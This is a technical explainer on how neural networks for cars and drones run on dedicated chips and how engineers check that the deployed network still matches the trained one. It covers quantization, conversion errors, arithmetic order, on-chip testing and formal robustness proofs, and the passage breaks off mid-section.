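# Assuring neural networks built into the chips of autonomous vehicles and drones

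## How neural networks are put into vehicle and drone chips

Autonomous cars and drones rely on neural networks, mathematical functions whose settings come from training on examples, to find pedestrians, lane markings, obstacles and other aircraft in their sensor data. The networks run on chips inside the car or drone because neither can count on a timely answer from a distant data centre. A car at 100 km/h covers almost 28 metres every second, and a drone may fly out of radio range. To justify deploying these machines, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Assurance is the evidence and argument that support confidence in its safety. It has to cover both the trained model, which is the network as it leaves training, and the chip that runs it.

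### What a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To produce a single output number, a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The inputs to the first layer might be the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and the outputs of the last layer might be the corners of a box and a score between 0 and 1 for "pedestrian". To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and each run of the finished network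 on one input is called an inference.

The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it. Many vision networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A layer with 3-by-3 grids, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has only 36,864 weights, but on a map of 200 by 200 positions it needs about 1.5 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. A detector can have dozens of layers, and a car has several cameras, each delivering perhaps 30 images a second.

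### Why cars and drones use dedicated chips

A general-purpose processor (CPU) spends much of its energy fetching instructions and working out what to do next. Inference needs little of that, because the sequence of multiplications is mostly known in advance and thousands of them can run in parallel. An accelerator, also called a neural processing unit (NPU), is a chip or part of a chip designed for this kind of work. It gives up flexibility to make room for more multipliers and adders.

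*The ZuSE-KI-Mobil AI Accelerator SoC* (Kempf, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) describes a German research chip for cars and drones and gives two reasons for building one. First, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce more data than ordinary embedded computers can process in real time. Second, the driving computer in an electric car draws on the same battery as the motor. Nearly all the power it uses also turns into heat, which the vehicle has to get rid of. On a drone, a heavier computer or cooler also shortens the flight.

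NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor is a current car chip. NVIDIA (2025) rates it at up to 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on 8-bit whole numbers; the company's 2021 chip reached 254 TOPS. The developer kit, a complete computer built around the chip, is rated at 350 watts and weighs about 6.2 kg. NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin* lists BYD, Volvo Cars and Xiaomi among the carmakers building on Thor. NVIDIA (2026) reported in March that Isuzu and the Japanese company TIER IV are developing an autonomous bus with it.

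Drones have much less computing and electrical power available. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, flies with a small computer, the Jetson Orin Nano Super. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* page lists 67 TOPS at 7 to 25 watts. ModalAI's *VOXL 2* is smaller still, a 16-gram board that combines the AI computer with the flight controller. It offers 15 TOPS and draws at most 7 watts.

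TOPS figures are a rough guide at best. The Jetson's successor, due in the first half of 2027, is rated at 78 TOPS, only 16% higher, but NVIDIA claims twice the inference performance, partly because of faster memory. Qualcomm quotes up to 77 "dense" TOPS for a 2026 processor aimed at enterprise drones, among other products. "Dense" means that the figure excludes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Some makers include these in their headline figures, so the figures are not directly comparable. None of them includes the time that multipliers spend waiting for weights, which depends on where the weights are stored.

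### Where the weights sit

Thor and the Jetson both run neural networks on GPUs and accelerators that load the weights from separate memory chips into their arithmetic units during each inference. GPUs (graphics processing units) were first built to draw images, but they also suit neural networks because both jobs require large amounts of parallel arithmetic. Thor is a system-on-chip, which puts a GPU, a CPU and other circuits on one piece of silicon.

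The research chip of Kempf and colleagues has the same basic arrangement. A small control processor runs a program that lists the layers in order. Transfer circuits load the input image and the weights from outside into a 4-megabyte memory next to the multipliers. The multipliers work through the layer, and the result becomes the input to the next one. The hardware handles weights as data, and new weights replace the old ones for the next layer.

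That makes the chip flexible, but moving weights from memory can limit its speed. Thor's memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, so a network with 10 gigabytes of weights, each read once per inference, could run at most 27 times a second, no matter how many multipliers the chip had. The flexibility is still a selling point. ModalAI advertises that owners can install new AI models as software on a drone already in service.

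A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits are set after manufacture, when it loads a configuration file. The file determines what each small block of logic does and which blocks connect. An engineer can build an accelerator on an FPGA and keep the weights in the chip's own memory blocks or in external memory, much as with a GPU. For a small network, the engineer can also write the weights into the configuration itself, so that a particular multiplier always multiplies by, say, 13. Changing that weight then requires generating a new circuit. Many FPGAs hold their configuration in ordinary rewritable memory, where an accidental bit change can alter the circuit as well as the numbers passing through it.

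**ASICs with fixed weights.** An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has circuits fixed at manufacture for one purpose. Most accelerators are ASICs or parts of one, but they still load their weights from memory. A rarer design fixes the weights too, as in the chip that the Canadian company Taalas has made for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The Next Platform (2026) reported that the factory writes the weights into read-only memory in the silicon, next to rewritable memory for working data and small adjustments. The company's co-founder Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternatives and uses a tenth of the power. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that the chip can run only this model, and Bajic acknowledges that compressing the weights to 3 and 6 bits reduces quality somewhat.

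AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine the company's technology with its own data-centre GPUs (AMD, 2026). Nobody involved presents the Taalas chip as a vehicle part. Its advantages in a vehicle would be low power use and weights that no software error can overwrite. But a carmaker that found a dangerous flaw in the network could correct only what can be changed through the chip's small rewritable part. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new model into silicon, and the chip in every car would then have to be replaced.

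**Analog chips.** Here a weight is a physical quantity, usually the conductance of a tiny memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. The chip applies each input as a voltage. The current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, which does the multiplication, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up by themselves:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This is the weighted sum from the layer formula, computed where the weights are stored, so almost no data has to move. But a conductance never exactly matches its intended value, and it drifts with time and temperature.

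**Neuromorphic chips** are inspired by the nervous system. Their artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, and a neuron uses little energy when it isn't sending any. The weights are typically stored in small memories spread across the chip, close to the neurons that use them. Some neuromorphic chips are analog, while others are fully digital.

### Three ways to go wrong

A performance insufficiency occurs when a network gives a wrong output even though the chip ran it exactly as designed. The network is not good enough for the situation, often because its training included too few similar examples.

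A systematic fault is an error in the design or in a tool, and every copy of the product has it. Such errors can enter between training the network and running it in a vehicle. NVIDIA's safety report for autonomous vehicles describes three separate computers for training the model, testing it in simulation and running it in the car. Before the network runs in the car, a conversion program usually rewrites it for the chip, often storing its weights as small whole numbers (quantization). The result is the deployed network, the function that the chip computes, which has its own number format, rounding and order of operations.

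A random hardware fault is a physical failure that occurs in one device at an unpredictable time. A transistor may wear out, or a particle from cosmic radiation may flip a stored bit. A fault that changes bits without damaging the chip is called a soft error. When a fault leads to a wrong result that nothing in the system reports, it is called silent data corruption.

The three are easy to tell apart in theory, but may not be in the field. Suppose a car approaches a man in a dark coat who is half hidden behind a parked van at dusk. The car brakes for any pedestrian with a score above 0.5. The chip computes a score of 0.31 for this man, so the car does not brake.

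The training images may have contained few people in dark coats at dusk. In that case, the trained model outputs 0.31 on any computer, and the chip has run the model correctly.

The conversion program can also write a wrong scaling factor into one layer. The trained model gives 0.82 for an image on the developer's computer, but every car of this type computes 0.31 for the same image.

Even if the deployed network is sound, a particle can flip a bit in one car's chip. For example, a weight of 5 is 00000101 as an 8-bit number. If the second bit from the left flips, it becomes 01000101, which is 69. Depending on where it occurs, a flipped bit can be harmless or can push the score below the threshold. An error in a stored weight lasts until the chip reloads that weight, while an error in an intermediate result is probably gone by the next image.

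In all three cases, a bystander sees the car fail to brake, and the car may log no error. The cause is even harder to find in some newer designs. In what NVIDIA calls end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor data directly into a path for the vehicle, so there may be no pedestrian score to check afterwards.

Investigators can separate the causes if the car recorded the exact input. They run it through the trained model on a reference computer, then through the deployed network on a second, healthy chip. If the reference model also misses the man, the network was not good enough. If the reference model detects him but the healthy chip does not, the conversion or the chip design is suspect. If both detect him, the cause was probably a random fault in the original car, but this is not proven, because a design error that depends on timing or temperature can also fail to recur.

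Rounding makes the distinction even less clear. Suppose the conversion program worked as intended, but the man's score fell from 0.51 to 0.49 because 8-bit numbers are less precise than the original ones. By the definitions above, this is a performance insufficiency, because the chip computed the deployed network as designed. But testing only the trained model would not have revealed it.

Random hardware faults, weak networks and conversion errors need largely different remedies. Better training data does not prevent faults caused by cosmic radiation. Running two identical chips side by side and comparing their results catches many random faults, but if the network is too weak or was converted incorrectly, both chips will produce the same wrong answer.

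### The vocabulary of approval

Verification means checking that a product meets its requirements, whether by test, analysis or mathematical proof. A joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), calls for the model to be verified separately on its final platform, for execution time and memory use as well as accuracy. Its basic requirement is that performance guarantees established on the development computer still hold on the aircraft.

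Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent assessor, that a product complies with a given set of rules. NVIDIA describes Thor as "developed for" the strictest automotive safety level, which is a statement of intent. Its December 2025 presentation calls Thor's operating system, DriveOS, "certifiable", and by March 2026 NVIDIA was calling the foundations of DriveOS "certified". The claim of certification applies to the operating system, not to how well a carmaker's network detects pedestrians.

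Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Engineers assign one to each hazard according to how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how well a driver or bystander could still avoid the harm. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs), which rank a function by the worst effect of its failure, from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic). The letters run in opposite directions, so D is the strictest level in a car but the second least strict in an aircraft.

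FIT stands for failures in time, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. A part rated at 10 FIT fails on average once in 100 million hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven one hour a day, would therefore have one such failure about every 100 days. FIT describes only random hardware faults. It doesn't cover systematic faults, which are present in every copy from the start, or performance insufficiencies, whose frequency depends on the roads and the weather rather than on hours of wear.

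How much changes when a network moves from an ordinary processor to a dedicated chip depends on the task:

| | Ordinary software on a general-purpose processor | Dedicated chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Developers can often test on the same type of processor, with the same number format, as in the product | Tests of the trained model are not enough; the deployed network needs its own tests, on the chip or an exact simulation of it |
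| **Updating** | New file, then repeat the affected tests | Weights in memory: new conversion and new file. FPGA: possibly a new circuit. Fixed weights: usually a new chip |
| **Fault detection** | Two processor cores can run the same instructions in step and compare results | Duplicating thousands of multipliers costs space and power, so designers often protect only the memory and selected circuits |
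| **Certification** | Established software rules fit the code, but fit learned weights poorly | Same difficulty with the weights, plus evidence about the chip and the conversion tools |

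## From the trained model to the chip: is it still the same network?

Engineers do most of their testing before they convert a network for the chip. The results count as evidence about the car or drone only if the deployed network is still the one they tested. People use "the same network" in three senses, and a converted network can be the same in only one of them.

### Three senses of "the same"

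Let T(x) be the trained model's output for an input x, and D(x) the deployed network's output.

1. Bit-for-bit equality: D(x) = T(x) for every possible input.
2. Equality within a tolerance: |D(x) − T(x)| ≤ ε for every possible input, with ε chosen beforehand.
3. Equal performance: D and T score about the same on a test set, for example within one percentage point of accuracy.

If D matches T bit for bit, everything engineers have established about T also holds for D, including any mathematical proof. Less carries over if the outputs only have to agree within a tolerance ε. In a classifier that picks the class with the highest score, changing each score by at most ε reduces the leading class's lead over the runner-up by at most 2ε, so the decision stays the same whenever the lead exceeds 2ε. For an image with a lead of 0.02, ε must be below 0.01 to guarantee the same decision. If D is only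 shown to perform as well as T overall, the two may still classify any given image differently.

Cima and colleagues also rank exact equality above agreement within a tolerance, and add a weaker condition that D and T agree on all but a small share of the inputs the system will meet in operation. Tests on sample images can estimate that share but cannot prove a claim about every possible input.

A converted network can be almost as accurate as the original and still give different answers. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) used a program called ONNX Runtime to convert ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to 8-bit integers. Accuracy on 7,854 images fell by 0.15 percentage points, a drop small enough to pass almost any acceptance test. But the converted network gave a different answer from the original for 4.07% of the images, or about 320. It corrected 102 of the original's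 mistakes, made 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining cases.

Converting the network with a second tool, LiteRT, changed its accuracy by 0.42 points and changed 2.42% of its decisions. For one photo, the original network gave 0.14 to "golden retriever" and 0.12 to "cocker spaniel". After the conversion, "cocker spaniel" scored 0.16 and became the network's answer. The converted network's accuracy is within a point of the original's, but its scores fail bit-for-bit equality and any tolerance tighter than 0.04.

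In an accuracy score, a missed pedestrian has the same weight as a harmless error such as confusing two dog breeds. A car's network can therefore become more dangerous after conversion without losing accuracy, for example if it starts missing some pedestrians but recognises an equal number of parked cars that it missed before.

Quantization caused these changes. Rane also made 34 conversions that kept 32-bit floating-point numbers throughout. On the tested images, none of them changed a decision, and their raw scores differed from the original network's by no more than 0.0045, so the conversions were close to the original but not all bit-for-bit equal to it.

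### Export and rewriting

Developers train networks in a framework such as PyTorch. An exporter then writes the network to a file in an exchange format, often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which lists the operators, their connections and the weights. Other software converts the file into a form the chip can run. ONNX's developers describe the format as runtime-agnostic, which makes it portable but leaves much of how the network is executed up to whoever builds the conversion software.

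During export, the network also has to switch from training mode to inference mode, because some layers behave differently in the two. Dropout, for example, randomly sets values to zero during training and should do nothing during inference. Batch normalization rescales values using the statistics of the current batch of images during training, but should use stored averages during inference. If the exporter gets this wrong, the exported network runs without reporting an error but computes different outputs.

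Each operator is then translated twice, from the framework's version to the exchange format's and from there to the chip's. Cima and colleagues warn that the versions may differ in how they handle edge cases, what a parameter means by default or how the input is encoded. For example, when a convolution reaches the border of an image, one framework may pad it with a column of zeros on the right, while another adds one on each side. This shifts every grid position by one pixel.

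Mistakes of this kind are common. *TorchLean* (2026) lists padding, data layout, number types and preprocessing among the frequent causes of failure in deep-learning software. The ONNX format also keeps changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of its operator set by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 changes to existing behaviour. According to Rane's summary of that study, a third of the converter failures produced an incorrect model rather than an error message.

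If a chip or its software lacks an operator that a network uses, someone has to replace it with others. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) describe a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. None of the code generators they considered supported its main operator, so they rebuilt the network by hand in another tool.

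The compiler also rearranges the network to make it faster. Fusion merges neighbouring operators so that the chip need not write intermediate results to memory, and constant folding calculates fixed expressions in advance. For example, if one layer multiplies by w and the next by a, the compiler can store the single weight aw. Cima and colleagues think it may be easy to prove that such changes leave the function intact. The function is unchanged in real-number arithmetic, but a chip rounds, so multiplying by aw can give a slightly different result from multiplying by w and then by a.

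Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Developers usually retrain the network afterwards, which produces a new model, and it is hard to show that the new model matches the old one on each input.

### Quantization

Integer arithmetic is often faster than floating-point arithmetic, and some chips support little else. Cima and colleagues give the usual formula for converting real numbers between α and β to integers of n bits. The step size is

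s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

and the converter stores a number x as

q = round(x / s) − z

where z shifts the range if it is not centred on zero. The chip treats q as the real number s(q + z).

When weights from −1 to 1 are stored in 8 bits, z is 0 and the step is 2/255, or about 0.0078. A weight of 0.30 equals 38.25 steps, so the converter stores 38, which stands for 0.298.

Rounding moves each weight in this range by at most half a step, about 0.0039, but these errors add up within a layer. With 3-by-3 grids and 64 input channels, each output is a sum of 576 products. If every input is 1, the sum could be off by as much as 576 × 0.0039, or about 2.3. Most of the errors cancel, though, because some weights move up and others down. A typical error in the sum is nearer 0.05, which is the standard deviation of a single rounding error (0.0023) times the square root of 576.

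A single outlier makes the rounding coarser for every other weight. If one weight of 8 widens the range to between −8 and 8, the step grows to 0.063 and a weight of 0.03 rounds to 0. Converters often give each channel its own scale for this reason.

Intermediate results also need a range, which depends on the image. Dynamic quantization computes the range for each input, which takes time. Static quantization fixes it in advance from statistics on a set of calibration images. If those images show only daytime roads, headlights at night may push a value above β, and the chip then cuts it off at β.

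The choice of calibration images has a surprisingly large effect. Rane built the 8-bit ResNet-50 twice with ONNX Runtime, using a different set of 256 calibration images each time. The two builds disagreed on 3.44% of the test images, almost as often as the first disagreed with the original. Repeating a conversion with new calibration images therefore produces a different network, even if nothing else has changed.

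Quantization can greatly reduce the accuracy of some networks. In Rane's tests, two compact classifiers, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0, lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points, depending on the tool. Any accuracy test would catch these losses. Rane used each tool's documented recipe, and a specialist who tuned the settings would probably lose less accuracy.

Cima and colleagues recommend quantizing during training instead of afterwards. In quantization-aware training, the training program simulates the rounding, so the weights adapt to it. The model still loses some accuracy, but it does so before engineers verify it.

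### Compilation, execution and the order of additions

A compiler next translates the network into the accelerator's instructions. There are usually several ways to carry out a convolution, and NVIDIA's cuDNN library can search for the fastest one on a given chip. The alternatives compute the same sum in a different order, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic, although it would not with real numbers.

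A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 exactly, but nothing in between. Take the sum

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

A chip that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right first rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ under the usual rule, and gets 0. A chip that subtracts first gets 1. A chip that holds intermediate results in a wider register gets 1 in either order.

Accelerators often use shorter formats, where the order of addition can change the result even with much smaller numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in 16 bits. Adding from the left gives 1, while adding the last two numbers first gives 0.

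The order of addition can vary even on a single chip. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) examines a GPU routine in which groups of threads add their partial sums to a total in an order that can change between runs. The same input can then produce different outputs, which makes a failed test harder to repeat. A fixed order solves this, but *CertiSum* (2026) points out that two implementations with different fixed orders can still disagree. An accumulator wide enough to avoid intermediate rounding gives the same bits in any order.

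Integers are easier in this respect, because integer sums are exact as long as they fit in the register. But the chip then has to scale each sum back to 8 bits, and chip and software makers do this in different ways. If the rescaled value is 12.5, one routine may round it to 12 and another to 13.

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file, with identical scales, on four processors and the GPU of an NVIDIA Jetson. Two processors that used the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000 test images. Pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965, although their accuracy was the same. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, every pair that Shin compared agreed on all 1,000. Shin tested only one device of each type, but differences this large seem unlikely to be quirks of individual chips.

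*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for ARM processors, reporting that with 8-bit integers the software's choice of routine no longer matters. However, Shin's comparison included two ARM processors that disagreed on 35 images. Until someone explains the discrepancy, engineers should measure their own combination of chip and software. The question also affects safety designs that compare the outputs of two different chips, because the chips could disagree on a few percent of images even when neither has a hardware fault.

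Shin also found a much worse failure, in which the software for a Qualcomm accelerator ignored the scales in the file and used different ones. The network compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. A rival accelerator's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is far safer. Both chips worked correctly with their makers' own quantization tools.

Smaller differences are easier to overlook. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports that the classifier ResNet-152 reached 76.6% accuracy on a Jetson AGX Orin with NVIDIA's TensorRT software but only 72.0% with ONNX Runtime. It attributes the gap to a combination of number precision, graph rewriting and the order of additions. The order of additions alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because none of Rane's 34 full-precision conversions changed a decision. TensorRT's default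 settings did change up to 9 of 7,854 decisions per network in Rane's tests, because they allow a shortened number format even when the developer asks for 32 bits.

### Specifying the function exactly

Nobody can check a chip for exact equality without an exact description of what it should compute. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels of detail:

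- Level 0 gives only the mathematics, in real numbers or integers of any size.
- Level 1 adds the number formats and what happens when a result does not fit. In signed 8-bit integers, for example, 127 + 1 could wrap around to −128 or stay at 127.
- Level 2 fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential.
- Level 3 assigns the operations to registers and arithmetic units and sets the rounding rule. Only here can D match T bit for bit.

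By their assessment, ONNX roughly meets level 0, though some operator definitions lack critical details. It falls short of level 1 because it does not define overflow. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard for stating properties a network should satisfy, runs into the same problem and notes that ONNX still has no formal semantics, that is, no mathematically exact definition of what a file computes.

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is trying to supply one. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the Portuguese company Critical Software. The group is writing a safety profile, which is a restricted version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. It wants to avoid diverging from the ONNX standard, according to Jenn's talk *SONNX*.

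The code repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows how this works for a first set of operators. The developers describe each operator in words, formulas and examples, then write a mathematical specification and a second, concrete version that works on data the way a C program would. They use the proof tool Why3 to prove that the concrete version fulfils the mathematical one and to extract C code from the concrete version. The complete network in the repository is a logistic regression, which has a single layer and is much simpler than a pedestrian detector.

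Verified code of this kind is unlikely to be fast enough for a car. *From models to Implementations*, a session at the 2026 chip-design conference DATE, describes the techniques for making compiled code fast as significantly different from those for ensuring that it conforms to the original model. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* proposes using the verified code as a trusted reference for testing the optimized code.

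In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Pires and colleagues criticise the usual route from TensorFlow or PyTorch to a chip because it runs through proprietary or opaque modules. They plan for AIDGE, a French open-source platform, to give each layer the same label in the model and in the generated source code, and to produce the same result whenever someone repeats a step. An engineer who finds a wrong number on the chip could then trace it back to a layer, although traceability does not ensure that the chip's numbers are correct.

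Valot and colleagues regard bit-for-bit equality as a very hard requirement and offer a way to justify a tolerance instead. For any input, the deployed network's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between the two networks' outputs. The simplest case uses the largest error on the test data. If that error is 0.55 for the trained model and the requirement allows 1.0, the conversion may change the output by up to 0.45.

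They apply the idea to several performance measures and take the strictest result. For the weight estimator, this was R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the estimates explain. The trained model achieved 0.841 against a required 0.83, and from this slack they calculated that D could differ from T by at most 0.008. Across 4,288 samples, they measured these largest differences:

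| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded chip | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer significant digits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

Only the 32-bit version ran on the embedded chip, an NXP processor with no neural accelerator. The others ran on an Intel server. The study did not include 8-bit integers, the usual choice for accelerators, but the failures at 10 and 12 bits are a discouraging sign for using them in a network that has to output a precise quantity.

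With this method, once designers have set the tolerance, whoever tests the chip needs only inputs and the trained model's outputs, not the correct answers. The designers also have a reason for the tolerance they set, whereas Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, finds that most tests of low-level routines use hand-picked tolerances that developers copy from test to test and rarely revisit. But the measured maximum covers only the samples tested, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work.

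### Testing on the target chip

Whatever the specification, engineers also have to run the converted network on the real chip. They feed it the same images as the trained model and count the disagreements. If each image independently has a probability p of causing a disagreement, the chance of seeing none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

If 100,000 independent, representative images produce no disagreement, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 images an hour, so this result is still compatible with about three disagreements an hour. By the same calculation, Rane's full-precision conversions, which showed no changes in 7,854 images, could produce about 40 an hour.

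To show with the same confidence that disagreements occur less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers would need to test about 324 million images without finding a disagreement. One chip could process them in 125 days at 30 frames a second, and 125 chips could do it in a day. Finding the images is harder. Driving for 3,000 hours would produce 324 million video frames, but successive frames are nearly identical, so they would provide far fewer independent images. The images must also represent the places, seasons and weather in which the vehicle will operate.

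Not every disagreement is dangerous, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often detect him in the next. But borderline images tend to occur in consecutive frames, since a pedestrian at dusk remains hard to detect for as long as he is half hidden.

Engineers can learn more from the chip test by splitting it in two. If the network uses integers and the specification defines every rounding step, a program on an ordinary computer can reproduce the chip's arithmetic exactly. Engineers first compare the chip's output with the program's bit for bit, and any mismatch reveals an error. They then compare the program with the trained model on as many images as their data centre can handle. This works only if the chip maker discloses how its chip rounds.

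Testing on difficult images also helps. Rane picked the 200 images, out of 2,000, on which the original network's top two classes were closest. All 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions also changed the decision on at least one of these 200 images, and none of the exact conversions did. The LiteRT version of ResNet-50 changed the decision on 51 of them, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Such a set can reveal a changed network with few images, but it can't replace the large random sample, because results on deliberately difficult images are a poor guide to how often disagreements occur on the road. Rane ran the tests on desktop processors and a GPU, so the method still has to be shown to work on vehicle accelerators.

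Cima and colleagues suggest avoiding part of the comparison by measuring the deployed network's errors against the correct answers, directly on the target hardware. The usual statistical guarantees about performance on new data depend on the measured error, the data and the type of model, but not on how developers arrived at the weights. Engineers can therefore derive these guarantees for the deployed network, however the conversion changed it. Running huge test sets on the target hardware is difficult, though, because flight computers are built to process live data in real time. Cima and colleagues still want engineers to compare the trained and deployed networks, because an unexplained difference may point to an error.

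Tests on separate images can also miss small differences that build up as a vehicle moves, because its output changes what its cameras see next. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) compared a robot-control network in PyTorch with a version exported to ONNX, with 300 attempts in each of two groups of tasks. In one group, the success rates were almost equal, at 73.3% and 74.0%. In the other, success fell from 56.7% to 33.0%. The comparison did not isolate which part of the export caused the drop. An earlier version failed every task, even though its outputs at each step were very similar to the original's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

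## What a formal proof about a network says about the chip

Tests on a chip cover only the images that someone has fed to it, a tiny share of those its camera could deliver. In formal verification, a program instead tries to prove that every input in a defined region produces an acceptable output. The standard example is local robustness. A network N is locally robust around an image x if it gives the same class to every image x′ within a distance ε:

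‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class of N(x′) = class of N(x)

If distance means the largest change to any pixel, ε might be 1/255, one step of brightness in an 8-bit image. For a photo of a pedestrian, a proof then shows that noise of this size cannot change the network's answer from "pedestrian" to "background". The proof covers only this photo and images within ε of it, and it does not show that the answer is right. A network can also be robust around a photo in which it misses a man in a dark coat, and it then misses him in every image within ε of that photo.

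### Proving robustness for three neurons

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

Let y be the score for "pedestrian" minus the score for "background", so the network reports a pedestrian when y is positive. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, y is 0.3. Does the network still report a pedestrian if each input can change by up to 0.1?

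Bound propagation answers this by passing ranges through the network layer by layer. The simplest form treats every range separately. With x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The resulting lower bound on y is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails.

But no input actually produces −0.1, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and h₂ is highest when x₁ is high. Better tools track the formulas as well as the ranges. Here x₁ − x₂ never falls below zero, so neither "max" operation has any effect and y simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5. This is at least 0.1, so the network is robust in this region.

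If a neuron's sum could have either sign, the tool cannot make this simplification. It can enclose the bent function between two straight lines, which keeps the proof valid but loosens the bounds. Or it can split the region into two cases and prove each separately, but splitting on 20 such neurons may produce about a million cases.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. The simple range method is sound but incomplete, since it failed to prove a true property. A program that searches for a counterexample and reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound. Soundness matters more for a safety case, because leaving a true property unproved is safer than reporting a false one as proved.

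Verifiers are ordinary software, so a bug can produce a wrong answer even when the method is sound on paper. In the annual competition for these tools, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case splitting. The runner-up's developers had an AI coding tool write their verifier over two months.

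### The missing premise

Given such a proof, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The network is robust around this image.
2. The chip implements the network.
3. So the chip is robust around this image.

The first two lines use "the network" to mean different things. Most verifiers prove something about a function on real numbers with unlimited precision, but the chip runs the deployed network, which only approximates that function.

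In the example, the proof guarantees a lead of at least 0.1. If the chip's value of y is always within less than 0.1 of the exact one, the answer stays "pedestrian". If the error can reach 0.15, the chip's lead could be −0.05. The argument therefore needs another premise:

largest |D(x′) − T(x′)| in the region < smallest proved lead

D is the lead that the chip produces, and T is the lead that exact arithmetic produces. The bound has to hold for every input in the region, so a maximum measured on samples, like the one from Valot and colleagues, is not enough.

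The competition's organisers have run into the same problem, because a tool may report a counterexample so close to the boundary between two classes that it works in one program and fails in another. Ladner and colleagues therefore run every reported counterexample in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the counterexample's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. They acknowledge that this makes the contest reproducible but does not settle which borderline counterexamples are valid on other systems.

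### Networks built to fail on particular hardware

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how badly the argument can fail without the extra premise. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Their environment ℰ stands for everything that affects the arithmetic, including the number format, the hardware, the software libraries and the order of operations. If that order can vary, one input x has a whole set of possible outputs, r(x, ℰ). To verify the deployed network, a tool has to prove that

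z ≥ 0 for every representable x within ε of the original image and every z in r(x, ℰ)

where z is the lead of the correct class.

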